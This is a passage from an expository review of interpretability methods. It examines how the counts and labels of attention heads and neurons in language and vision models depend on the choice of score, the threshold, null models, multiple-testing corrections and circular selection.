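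The training study shows that the induction screen also misses heads. Head 15 in layer 3 of OLMoE attends to earlier copies of the current token and never has an induction selectivity above 1, but disabling it reduced induction accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for matched heads. The study also followed three heads in Pythia 1B that began as induction heads and later became first-token heads. Disabling them reduced accuracy by 10.2 points early in training but did not reduce it at the end. For these heads, unlike head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M, the first-token label coincided with the end of their role in induction.

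Heads with the same attention pattern can also have different effects in different models. Xu's third paper uses sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the correct name. Disabling them in OLMoE reduced accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for ten random sets of heads. In Pythia 1B, disabling the five selected heads raised accuracy by 7 points.

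## How counts of inactive and retrieval heads depend on score and threshold

Some researchers call a head "dormant" or "inactive" if it puts most of its attention on the first token. By this rule, nearly every head in Llama 2 7B would be inactive, since 92% have a first-token sink. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with 11 others and found that different rules pick out largely different heads.

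### Twelve scores for inactivity

Each token has a *value vector*, the information that a head can take from it. The head's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its token's attention weight. A head can therefore contribute almost nothing if, for example, it attends to one token whose value vector is close to zero, or to many such tokens. The six basic scores measure the attention weights, the value vectors or the outputs. The norm of a vector is its length.

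| Score | Flags a head when |
|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | It puts a lot of attention on the first token |
| Average entropy of query distributions | It concentrates its attention on few tokens |
| First token value vector norm | The first token's value vector is short |
| Average value vector norm | The value vectors are short on average |
| Last token head output norm | The output at the last position is short |
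| Average head output norm | The outputs are short on average |

Each score also has a layer-normalised version, which divides a head's score by the average for its layer. This adjusts for the large differences in raw scores between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, a value vector norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

The first score ignores the value vectors, so a high score doesn't show that a head is inactive. For example, if a head puts 90% of its attention on a first token whose value vector is zero and 10% on a token whose value vector has length 10, its output has length 1. That is the same length as if it had put all its attention on a token whose value vector has length 1. The score also misses heads whose sink isn't the first token. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and OLMo-2 7B uses two sinks.

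Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran all the scores on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 web texts, setting each threshold so that about 10% of heads passed. They measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The last-token and average output norms agreed most, at 0.58, which means their sets had about 73% of heads in common. The heads with the most first-token attention shared 61% with the set picked by the normalised version of that score, but less than 19% with the set picked by any other score. Two random sets of this size would have 10% in common. The base rate was the same for every score, so the counts alone would not show that the scores picked different heads.

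### Zeroing the flagged heads

To choose between the definitions, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether a model could do without the flagged heads. They set the outputs of those heads to zero in 14 models and gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. They tried seven thresholds for each score, zeroing at most about 30% of heads, and also zeroed random heads for comparison. For each score, they found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The table below averages their results by model family.

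| Family | Models | First-token weight | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4 | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All | 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The layer-normalised average output norm did best in eight of the 14 models, and first-token weight did best in three. This is good evidence that output size predicts which heads a model can do without better than first-token weight does, although much of the average difference comes from OLMo-2.

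The 12% headline figure is less reliable. It uses whichever of the 11 scores worked best for each model, so no single score reaches it. In Qwen2.5 3B, for example, 8.8% of heads could be removed using the best score, but only 7.3% using the layer-normalised output norm. The figure also doesn't subtract the share of heads that could be removed at random, and a model can probably lose a few random heads before its accuracy drops by 1%.

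The program chose the heads again for every question, so a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. The 12% result therefore doesn't mean that anyone could permanently delete 12% of a model's heads. It also doesn't distinguish heads that do nothing from heads whose work other heads duplicate, because removing either kind would leave accuracy unchanged.

The share also depends on the benchmark. It rises from 12% to 14% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and to 21% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call 12% conservative. But for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the first-token rule gives 1%, 12% and 31% on the three benchmarks, so the share on one benchmark is a poor guide to the share on another.

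The threshold needed to flag a given share of heads can also vary between datasets. To flag 15% of heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct, the first-token threshold had to be 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The threshold of 0.3 that Gu and colleagues used for sinks would flag fewer than 15% on all three. Text length is a likely reason, since the MMLU prompts run to about 3,000 tokens and a fixed share of attention is harder to reach in longer texts. The threshold for the layer-normalised output norm ranged only from 0.435 to 0.473.

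### Counting retrieval heads

A *retrieval head* copies a needed fact from earlier in a long text. The usual test hides a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In Wu and colleagues' original method, a head counts as copying a token if it puts its highest attention weight on that token in the needle while the model is generating the same token. The head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies, according to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A head counts as a retrieval head if its score reaches a threshold that the researcher chooses, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes as a hyper-parameter.

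Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a score that takes less compute to study how these heads interact with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE, the usual way to encode token positions in a transformer, rotates the vectors that attention heads compare. A head's score is the share of test texts in which, at the point where the answer begins, its highest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle. With a threshold of 0.1, Bayram found 42 retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B, 47 in Llama 3.1 8B, 59 in Qwen2.5 7B and 87 in OLMo-2 7B, which is 4% to 9% of each model's heads.

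Bayram acknowledges that the counts depend on the threshold and the length of the texts. The count for OLMo-2 ranged from 81 to 95 between runs, and changing only the random seed moved the count for Llama 2 from 42 to 33. Bayram counted 300 to 449 retrieval heads in most versions of OLMo-2 saved late in the first stage of training, several times as many as in the released model. Bayram doesn't explain the drop. Later training may have removed most of these heads, or the detection settings may have differed.

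How researchers combine measurements from different tokens affects the counts even more. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the original copying criterion to each generated token separately. The table compares its counts with Bayram's for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Lin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version.

| Definition | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
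| Copies from the needle at a given token (average) | 13 | 1.3% |
| Attends most to the needle in over 10% of texts | 47 | 4.6% |
| Copies from the needle at least once | 238 | 23% |

The last count can only grow as the researcher tests more text, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how much text was tested. The average per token doesn't have this problem, but it measures only how many heads copy at once, not whether they are the same heads each time. Lin and colleagues found that they often weren't. Across five models, the intersection over union between the heads copying at a given token and the top 20 heads overall was between 0.18 and 0.46.

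### Different scores, different heads

To check the score that takes less compute, Bayram compared it with a stricter one. The stricter score is computed by giving the model the correct answer and measuring how much each head attends from the answer's tokens back to the needle. On OLMo-2, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical orderings. When Bayram selected the same number of top heads by each score, the intersection over union was 47% for OLMo-2 and 22% for Qwen2.5. This means the two sets shared about 64% of their heads in OLMo-2 and 36% in Qwen2.5. That overlap is well above the 8% or so expected by chance, but too low for a list of individual heads to be reliable.

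Small samples probably explain only part of this disagreement. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled the top 5% of heads in models that process both text and images, scoring each head by its attention from the question to the evidence. They repeated the detection in two models on separate samples of 20 examples, and the labelled sets overlapped by 85% to 98%. For image retrieval, 94% of the heads in the top 5% in only one sample were in the top 7% in the other. Changing the text length had a larger effect. The sets for texts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens overlapped by 60% to 76%, depending on the task.

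Zhang and colleagues also scored heads by attention from the question to the relevant passage, using realistic questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the original score. For the top 64, the overlap was 32. The overlaps expected by chance are 1 and 4. Both scores clearly detect something related to retrieval, but their rankings differ most among the top heads, which are the ones papers usually study.

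### Conclusions that survive a change of heads

Bayram argues that the disagreement doesn't matter if the conclusions stay the same. One conclusion is about query weights, which a head uses to form the vectors it compares with earlier tokens. Retrieval heads have smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen2.5 and larger ones in OLMo-2. With the stricter score, the difference went from −0.58 to −0.62 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 and from +0.28 to +0.45 in OLMo-2. Both differences also kept the same sign at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.3.

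This makes it unlikely that the directions are an artifact of the low-compute score. But it is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, because the sets have 36% and 64% of their heads in common, and those heads could produce the effect both times. A better test would exclude the common heads and compare the rest. Both scores also rely on attention to the needle, so they could share the same bias.

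Bayram's second conclusion is that retrieval depends on the dimensions that RoPE rotates slowly, and that this dependence is specific to retrieval heads. Bayram set these dimensions to zero in half of the detected heads and measured recall, the share of needles that the model reported correctly. The effect in the table is this recall minus the recall after zeroing the fast-rotating dimensions instead. The control zeroes the slowly rotating dimensions in other heads in the same layers.

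| Model | Score used to select heads | Effect on recall | Recall with control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Cheap | −0.93 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stricter | −1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | Cheap | −0.21 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | Stricter | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the score doesn't change the direction of the effect in either model, even though the two Qwen2.5 sets shared only about a quarter of their heads. In Mistral, however, the effect isn't specific to retrieval heads under the score that takes less compute, because treating the control heads also did a lot of damage. Bayram concludes that this score picked the wrong heads in Mistral. This is plausible, since the stricter score is closer to the original definition, but it means that the conclusion about specificity depends on the choice of score.

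The original score failed more clearly in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. When they disabled the top 32 heads by their own score, Llama 3.1 8B almost completely lost its ability to find the needle. Disabling the top 32 by the original score did much less damage. A researcher who used only the original score would have underestimated how much the model relies on a few heads.

Conclusions seem to hold up better when only the test data change. In one of the image models, Li and colleagues disabled the heads they had found on short texts and tested the model on long ones. Accuracy fell to 9% on text needles and to zero on image needles. Heads found on long texts were just as important on short texts. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 16 heads of Llama 3.1 8B to search long documents. When they detected the heads again with a new random seed or longer texts, the results did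 not differ significantly, though they caution that this doesn't prove the sets of heads are equivalent.

### Counts as curves over thresholds

A researcher can avoid relying on one threshold by plotting the number of heads that score at least *t* against *t*. A null model gives a second curve, and dividing its count by the observed count estimates the share of false labels at each threshold. The following invented counts are for two networks with 384 heads each.

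| Threshold | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Network B | 45 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Null model for B | 27 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated false share in B | 60% | 30% | 13% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.1, both networks have 20 labelled heads. This is a fair description of A, where any threshold in the range gives nearly the same answer. In B, the count falls by a factor of 15 over the same range, so "20 heads" mostly reflects the choice of threshold. The null curve is still necessary for A, because a flat curve shows only that the count is stable. (Choosing the most favourable threshold afterwards would also require a statistical correction.)

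Bayram reports that the conclusion about query weights holds at several thresholds but doesn't give the counts at each. Those counts would help explain Bayram's finding that the number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2 rose abruptly after 2 trillion tokens of training. If many heads had scores just below the threshold of 0.1, a small, gradual increase could push them over it at about the same time. Plotting the count against the threshold before and after the jump would show whether the scores had also changed abruptly.

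When scores have different units, the share of heads selected makes a better horizontal axis. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of heads zeroed, and they read their 12% figure from these curves at a loss of 1%. A single point on such a curve can miss large effects, as Bayram's results for Mistral show. Zeroing the slow dimensions in the top 30 of 97 retrieval heads barely changed recall (−0.005), but the change was −0.225 with 60 heads and −0.69 with all 97. Testing only the top 30 would have suggested that Mistral doesn't need these dimensions.

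Plotting a side effect on the same axis also helps. When Li and colleagues disabled the top 1%, 5% and 10% of image-retrieval heads, accuracy on questions about long documents was 23%, 10% and 3%, respectively, and the share of answers that degenerated into repetition was 1%, 6% and 28%. They chose 5% because the top 10% seemed to include heads with other functions.

### When a gap makes the threshold harmless

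The choice of threshold hardly matters if a wide gap separates the high-scoring heads from the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found such a gap in an image model with 144 heads. One head put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of a chest X-ray, where a hospital had stamped text. The next highest figure was 12.4%, so any threshold between the two selects only that head. The measurement appears to come from one X-ray, and the gap might be narrower on others.

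Evidence for a gap has to come from the ungrouped scores. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also classified 200 X-rays by how much more attention this head paid to the corner than to the lungs. They called a ratio above 2 "spurious" and argued that any threshold from 2 to 10 would give the same groups, because the average ratios were 57.5 and 0.77. But they had formed the groups with the threshold of 2, so some separation was guaranteed. A group averaging 57.5 could also include many images with ratios between 2 and 10. Counting the images in that range would test the claim directly.

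Retrieval scores don't seem to have a clear gap in which to place a threshold. In the data from Li and colleagues, a few heads have high scores and most are close to zero, but many of the heads that crossed the 5% cutoff had only small changes in score. Even a clear gap would settle the count for only one score, since another score could have its own gap and select different heads.

### Plotting scores instead of assigning labels

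A researcher exploring a model may not need a threshold. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that shows a model's heads as points on a scatter plot. The user chooses which score or other property sets each axis and the points' colour. A head just below some cutoff then appears next to one just above it, and a head with high scores for two functions doesn't need a single label. The user can also select a head and see which tokens it attends to in many texts.

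This inspection can reveal what a score leaves out. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the induction score works well for heads that match identical tokens but fails for "fuzzy" induction heads, which match related tokens. At the word "gleam", one such head attends to the line break after "dream", the earlier rhyme. Luger and colleagues also examined a head already known to help track the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, but it also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. A label based on any one of these behaviours would be correct but would omit most of what the head does.

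The plot doesn't replace a count or a null model. Users still choose which scores to plot, and they tend to start with the most extreme heads, some of which may be extreme by chance. Comparing how common a function is in two models still requires a threshold or the full curves.

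## Testing attention-head roles against chance

A p-value for an attention head's role depends on what the researcher counts as chance. Researchers have defined chance as an unrepresentative sample of sentences, attention weights that land on random positions, a random group of heads, or a random ordering of heads. A head can pass a test against any of these without having its labeled role.

### Variation between sentences

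Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, sorted the 144 heads of BERT into four roles. Local heads attend to nearby tokens, syntactic heads to grammatically related words, block heads to the current sentence, and delimiter heads to the special tokens that mark the start of a text and the ends of sentences. For each role, they listed the tokens that a head should attend to from a given position and called this set the sieve. The *sieve bias score* is the head's average weight on a token in the sieve, divided by its average weight on any token in the text. Since the weights add up to 1,

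sieve bias = (weight on the sieve / tokens in the sieve) × tokens in the text.

A head that puts 40% of its attention on the two delimiters of a 30-token text scores 0.4/2 × 30 = 6. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1.

The scores vary widely between texts, and a few extreme texts can push up the average. Pande and colleagues therefore used a hypothesis test rather than only comparing the average with a threshold. Their null hypothesis was that a head's mean score over all possible texts is at most 3. They measured each head on 1,000 texts, calculated how far its average lay above 3 relative to the sampling error, and assigned the role if the one-tailed p-value was below 0.05.

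Suppose a head's scores have a standard deviation of 4. With 1,000 texts, the standard error of the average is 4/√1,000, or 0.13, and the head needs an average of about 3.21 to pass. With 100,000 texts, 3.02 would be enough. The test accounts for sampling error, but as the sample grows it approaches a plain threshold of 3. It doesn't model a head without the role, so it can't estimate how many such heads would pass. Pande and colleagues state that a randomly initialised head would score about 1 for every role, but they report no measurement of this. They chose 3 because it is the first whole number above 2.8, the average score across all heads and roles, so the threshold doesn't come from a null model.

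They tested every head for every role separately, up to 576 tests per dataset, and mention no correction for multiple testing. The number of false rejections is probably much lower than 29, which is 5% of 576. A head has a 5% risk of false rejection only if its true mean is exactly 3, and most heads were far from that, since only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. A correction would probably have changed few labels.

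The base rates are a bigger concern. On average over four datasets, 73% of heads were delimiter heads and only 9% had no role. Learning that a head is a delimiter head therefore gives about 0.4 bits of information, not much more than the first-token label does in OLMo 1B.

If scores are averaged over all tokens, a head that never looks outside the current sentence scores about 2 on a two-sentence text, however long the sentences are. No head could then reach the score of 3 required for the block label, yet Pande and colleagues report block heads in all three datasets that contain sentence pairs. They don't explain how they combined token scores into one score per text. They may have counted filler tokens in the text length, which would also raise the score of a head with no preference above 1.

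### Heads that match a role for another reason

On average, 71% of the syntactic heads in BERT were also local heads. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, so a head that attends to neighbouring words can score well on the syntactic sieve even if it is insensitive to grammar. Such a head would be a useful null model for the syntactic role.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for heads that attend to words that disambiguate other words. The disambiguating word often comes directly before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head would seem to qualify. The study therefore subtracted each head's general attention to the previous token from its attention to the disambiguating word. It then tested whether the difference was above zero, controlling the false discovery rate across all heads and saved versions of the model. In a model with 410 million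 parameters, 11 heads passed.

Another approach keeps the words and removes the grammatical relation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, found that many of the heads ranked highest for a relation in BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, responded to common word pairs whether or not the relation was present. One of their two controls replaced a word with another form of it, such as "introduced" with "introduction", which made the sentence ungrammatical. The other labelled two unrelated words in a sentence as if they were related. Heads that did well on these controls moved down the ranking.

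With the controls, four methods of ranking the heads agreed more closely. Without them, the rank correlations between methods were all below 0.38 in BERT and below 0.49 in RoBERTa. The controls raised every correlation by at least 0.10. The top-ranked heads were also better at finding related words that rarely occur together, by 9 percentage points in BERT and 4 in RoBERTa. This second result is more convincing, because rankings that agree can still be wrong.

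### Shuffled attention weights

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) studied five transformers trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They tested whether heads attend to *contacts*, meaning pairs of amino acids that are close together in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head, they calculated the share of attention weights above 0.3 that connected the two amino acids in a contact. This share was between 44.5% and 63.2% for the best head in each model, while contacts make up 1.3% of all pairs.

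They first compared these shares with the 1.3% background rate, using a two-proportion test. Because they had searched all heads for the best ones, they applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.00035 in the model with 144 heads and 0.000065 in the one with 768. In every model, the ten best heads had p-values well below the threshold.

Chance in this test means picking pairs at random. The test treats every strong weight as a separate observation, although many come from the same protein. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) warns that counting several measurements of one subject as independent makes effects look more significant than they are. This inflation hardly matters for a rise from 1.3% to 45%, but it could matter for a small difference.

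Vig and colleagues also considered two null models, a network with random weights and one trained on shuffled protein sequences. Neither produced any attention weights above 0.3, so the share of strong weights that connect contacts was undefined (zero divided by zero). The researchers could conclude that strong attention results from training on real proteins, but not that it lands on contacts more often than chance would predict. Random weights can be a demanding null model for other kinds of label, but here they left no strong attention weights to compare.

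The replacement null model kept the trained network and shuffled its attention. For example, a head's weights from one position might change from 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 to 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Each head kept the same number of strong weights, from the same positions in the same proteins, but the weights pointed to random positions.

The table shows some results for attention to particular amino acids in the model with 144 heads. "Best head" is the highest share of strong attention that any head gives to that amino acid.

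| Amino acid | Share of all positions | Best head | Best head after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 4.6% | 98.3% | 7.6% |
| Cysteine | 1.3% | 83.2% | 9.3% |
| Leucine | 9.4% | 44.1% | 13.9% |
| Glutamic acid | 6.9% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Glutamine | 3.8% | 7.1% | 9.2% |

The trained network beat the shuffled one for 19 of the 20 amino acids, usually by a wide margin. No shuffled head gave more than 15% of its strong attention to any one amino acid, but for 16 of them, at least one trained head gave more than 25%.

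The best shuffled head is also well above the background rate in every row. One reason is that it was chosen as the best of many heads. Vig and colleagues included heads with as few as 100 strong weights, and if all 144 heads had only that many, the best one for glutamine would reach about 9% by luck alone. The other likely reason is that shuffling leaves each weight in its own protein. The same head is best for cysteine before and after shuffling, probably because its strong weights are mostly in proteins with a lot of cysteine.

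The two checks disagree for glutamine. Its best head, with a share of 7.1%, passes the corrected test against the background rate (p < 0.00001), but the best shuffled head has a higher share. The original head may well have a real but slight preference for glutamine. However, its share is weak evidence of specialisation, because picking the best of many heads can produce one that high by chance.

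Vig and colleagues measured how similarly the heads in five models attend to each pair of amino acids, and correlated this with a standard table of how readily one amino acid can replace another in a protein. The correlations were between 0.60 and 0.75. After shuffling, they were between −0.05 and 0.02 in four models but 0.21 in the fifth, so a correlation of 0.2 in that model would not have been evidence that its attention reflects these substitutions.

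This null doesn't preserve a head's preference for certain distances. Contacts are more common between amino acids that are fairly close in the chain, so a head that always attended seven positions ahead could beat its shuffled version without any sensitivity to folding. Shuffling weights only among positions at similar distances would be a stricter test.

In language models, the first token needs special treatment. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes a similar shuffle, used to find the layers that attend most to a phrase placed before a prompt. It leaves out the current token and, because of the attention sink, the first token. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the first token of a 100-token text and 30% on a ten-token phrase. If the shuffle included the sink, that 60% would land in the phrase in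 one shuffle out of ten, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1, even though the phrase receives three times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

With too few random draws, no result can remain significant after correction for multiple tests. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares each set of heads in a model for images and text with only 20 random sets. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048, but correcting for 12 settings requires a p-value below 0.0042. For two of the settings, the study repeats the test with 250 random sets, which lowers the minimum to just under 0.004.

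### Testing heads on the score that selected them

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for selecting part of a dataset and then analysing that part with the same data. It warns that this invalidates a statistical test unless the result is independent of the selection. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates the problem with simulated brain scans under four conditions, A to D. The region selected for responding more to A than to D also appears, in the same data, to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01), although the true difference is zero. The false effect disappears when the region is selected using separate data.

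*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, February 2026) reports a test of attention heads that is circular in this way. Balogh searched GPT-2 small for heads that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text, and compares them to a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that checks whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a member but sometimes gives a false alarm. The test used 100 groups of three sentences: one with a repeated word, one without, and one with a synonym in place of the repetition. Balogh defines selectivity as the average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position.

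Four of the 144 heads had selectivities of 146, 74, 53 and 51. The fifth-highest value was 2.7, so any threshold between 3 and 50 would have selected the same four. Balogh drew 10,000 random groups of four heads, and none had an average selectivity as high as the selected group's.

This outcome was practically certain before the test began. There are 17,178,876 possible groups of four among the 144 heads, and only one contains the four highest scores, so no other group can match its average. The true p-value is therefore 1 in 17 million, and would be the same if the scores were random numbers. Balogh also reports a rank test with a p-value below 10⁻⁷. That is circular too, since 1 in 17 million is the probability that four heads chosen at random hold the top four ranks.

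A valid permutation test would repeat the selection of heads after each shuffle. Balogh could have shuffled which words counted as repeated, recalculated the selectivity of all 144 heads, and averaged the top four each time. If the average for the real top four exceeded nearly all of the shuffled averages, selection alone would be unlikely to explain the result. Choosing the heads on half of the sentences and testing them on the other half would also have worked.

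The circularity matters little here because Balogh has other evidence. Balogh tested each head separately, comparing its attention to repeated words with the baseline, and applied a Bonferroni correction for all 144 heads. The correction accounts for the search, and the four heads passed with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. A network with random weights had no such heads. Balogh also measured the four heads on 761 Wikipedia passages that were not used to select them. Their selectivities were 49, 54, 23 and 15, compared with an average of 0.6 for other heads in the same layers.

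These values are lower than the original ones. Selecting the highest-scoring heads tends to inflate their scores, but this can't explain most of the fall, because the head that dropped from 146 to 49 had a 95% confidence interval of 105 to 201 on the original sentences. Balogh attributes the fall to the frequent repetition of words like "the" in ordinary text, since the heads respond less to those words.

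### A head that passed but lost its label

Head 0 in layer 3, with a selectivity of 51, passed all of these tests, but Balogh later withdrew its label. A Bloom filter gives more false alarms as it fills up, so Balogh measured how often each head gave one, counting a false alarm whenever a new word put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier text. In the first version of the experiment, this head's false alarms increased with the number of different words almost exactly as the formula for Bloom filters predicts, but the texts with more different words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, both this head and the ordinary heads used as controls gave a false alarm every time, even with only five different words.

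No test against chance could have caught this, because the head's high score was not due to chance. The alternative explanation was that the head had a different function, which Balogh describes as attending broadly to all earlier text.

That explanation isn't fully convincing either. The head's selectivity is 51, whereas a head that attended equally to all earlier words would have a selectivity of about 1. The false-alarm test adds up attention over the whole earlier text, so a head that spreads its attention widely when it finds no match would fail, even if it reliably picks out repeated words. But the head ranks only 50th of 144 on an existing test for duplicate-token heads, while the other three rank first, second and fourth. It probably favours repeated words in some contexts, but it isn't a dedicated detector of them.

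The remaining three are therefore mostly a rediscovery of known duplicate-token heads, as Balogh acknowledges. The evidence that one of them works like a Bloom filter is weak. Balogh reports a perfect fit (R² = 1.0) for head 11 in layer 1, but the curve has only five points, and three of them are at 100%. A formula with two adjustable parameters can easily fit the other two points.

The withdrawn label also casts some doubt on the base rates in other models. Balogh counts 3 such heads among the 384 in GPT-2 medium, 27 among the 720 in GPT-2 large and 4 among the 144 in Pythia 160M, but reports the fixed-length control only for GPT-2 small, where it removed one candidate in four.

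### Looking up four heads in another ranking

Choosing heads with one measurement and testing them with an independent one avoids circular selection. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tried this with the 192 heads in six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun left these layers unchanged and trained a small interface that let them process strings of bits instead of text. The tasks were copying, recalling associated items, binary addition and predicting a simple cellular automaton, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule. Bektursun then disabled one head at a time to find which heads mattered most for each task.

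Bektursun also ran 95 English sentences through the model and scored each head by how strongly it attends to other occurrences of the current word. Four heads that were first or second in importance for at least one bit task ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st out of 192 on this copying score. All four were among the 38 heads that scored at least 1.5 times the average.

If importance for the bit tasks had nothing to do with the copying score, the four heads would be a random draw from the ranking. The first would be in the top 38 with a probability of 38/192. If it was, 37 of the remaining 191 places would be in the top 38, and so on:

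38/192 × 37/191 × 36/190 × 35/189 = 0.0013, or about 1 in 740.

This follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, which gives the probability of drawing a given number of marked items without putting any back. The result depends heavily on the cutoff.

| Cut | Heads inside the cut | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 1 of 4 | 0.28 |
| Top 20 | 2 of 4 | 0.055 |
| Top 25 | 2 of 4 | 0.083 |
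| Top 30 | 3 of 4 | 0.012 |
| Top 31 | 4 of 4 | 0.0006 |
| Top 38 | 4 of 4 | 0.0013 |
| Top 45 | 4 of 4 | 0.0027 |

Moving the cut from 30 to 31 lowers the p-value by a factor of about 20, because the last of the four heads is ranked 31st. A researcher who chose the cut after seeing the ranks could report a p-value anywhere from 0.28 to 0.0006. Bektursun states that the threshold of 1.5 times the average was fixed in advance.

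### Correcting for the search

Geneticists have an exact correction for choosing the best cut. In *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences*, Eden, Lipson and colleagues (2007) calculate the hypergeometric p-value at every possible cut and keep the lowest. Their corrected p-value is the fraction of random orderings that would produce a value at least as low at some cut.

For Bektursun's four heads, the lowest p-value is 0.00057, at the top 31. A random ordering does at least as well if two of the four heads take the top two places, if three are in the top 11, or if all four are in the top 31. These conditions hold for 74,130 of the 54,870,480 possible sets of four ranks, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.0014. Correcting for the search over cuts therefore raises the p-value by a factor of 2.4, to a value that happens to be almost the same as at the top 38, so the choice of cut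 alone doesn't undermine the finding.

Bektursun corrected for the search by randomly shuffling the scores 10,000 times. A shuffle counted as a success if all four heads passed under any of the permitted choices.

| Permitted choices | p-value |
|---|---|
| Copying score, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three scores, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Copying score, top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 |
| Any of the three scores and three cuts | 0.0133 |

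The other two scores measure induction and attention to the previous token. Four heads that are all in the top 30 are also in the top 50, so the third row is the probability that all four are in the top 50, which is 0.0042 by the formula. With three separate attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.0125, close to the last row. By the same reasoning, the second row should be about three times the first. It isn't, so the simulation for the second row probably didn't allow for three separate attempts.

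These figures all leave out a fifth head that was also first or second in importance for at least one task. It ranks 114th on the copying score, and Bektursun's rule names a head only if it is also in the top 38 on that score. The four named heads were therefore certain to be in the top 38, so testing only those four is partly circular. Bektursun discloses this and calculates a probability of 0.006 that at least four of the five heads would be in the top 38 by chance.

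Applying the correction from Eden and colleagues to all five heads gives a p-value of 0.0075. If Bektursun could have used any of three scores, the p-value could be up to three times as high, or about 0.02. Bektursun actually scored the heads in eight ways, and allowing for all eight would raise that upper limit to 0.06. The two measurements are probably associated, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value of 1 in 740 would imply.

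The calculation also treats all 192 heads as interchangeable, although three of the four named heads are in the same layer. If that layer were important for the bit tasks and also had many heads with high copying scores, the two rankings would overlap even if copying score and importance were unrelated within each layer. Shuffling the scores only within layers would test this. Bektursun reports only one comparison within a layer, and it uses a different task, in which a simulated robot moves cubes. There, disabling heads with higher copying scores did less damage (correlation 0.37, p = 0.039). Bektursun therefore claims only that heads with high copying scores are more common among the important heads across the six layers, not that the score predicts which heads in a layer will matter.

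## Neurons labelled with concepts and languages

A detector for neurons may compare each neuron with more than a thousand concepts and keep the best match, whereas a detector for attention heads usually checks for a handful of patterns. With so many concepts, at least one will fit almost any neuron to some degree, so a label depends heavily on how the detector measures fit and how close a fit it requires.

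### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced what was probably the first automatic method for labelling neurons in image models. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit scans the image for one pattern and produces a map of its activation at every location. Bau and colleagues combined several image collections in which people had marked the regions that show things such as a lamp, a wheel or a striped texture.

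For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. The regions above that level form the unit's mask. The program then measures how well the mask overlaps with each of 1,197 concepts, using intersection over union, counted here in pixels. If the best-matching concept scores above 0.04, the program labels the unit with that concept.

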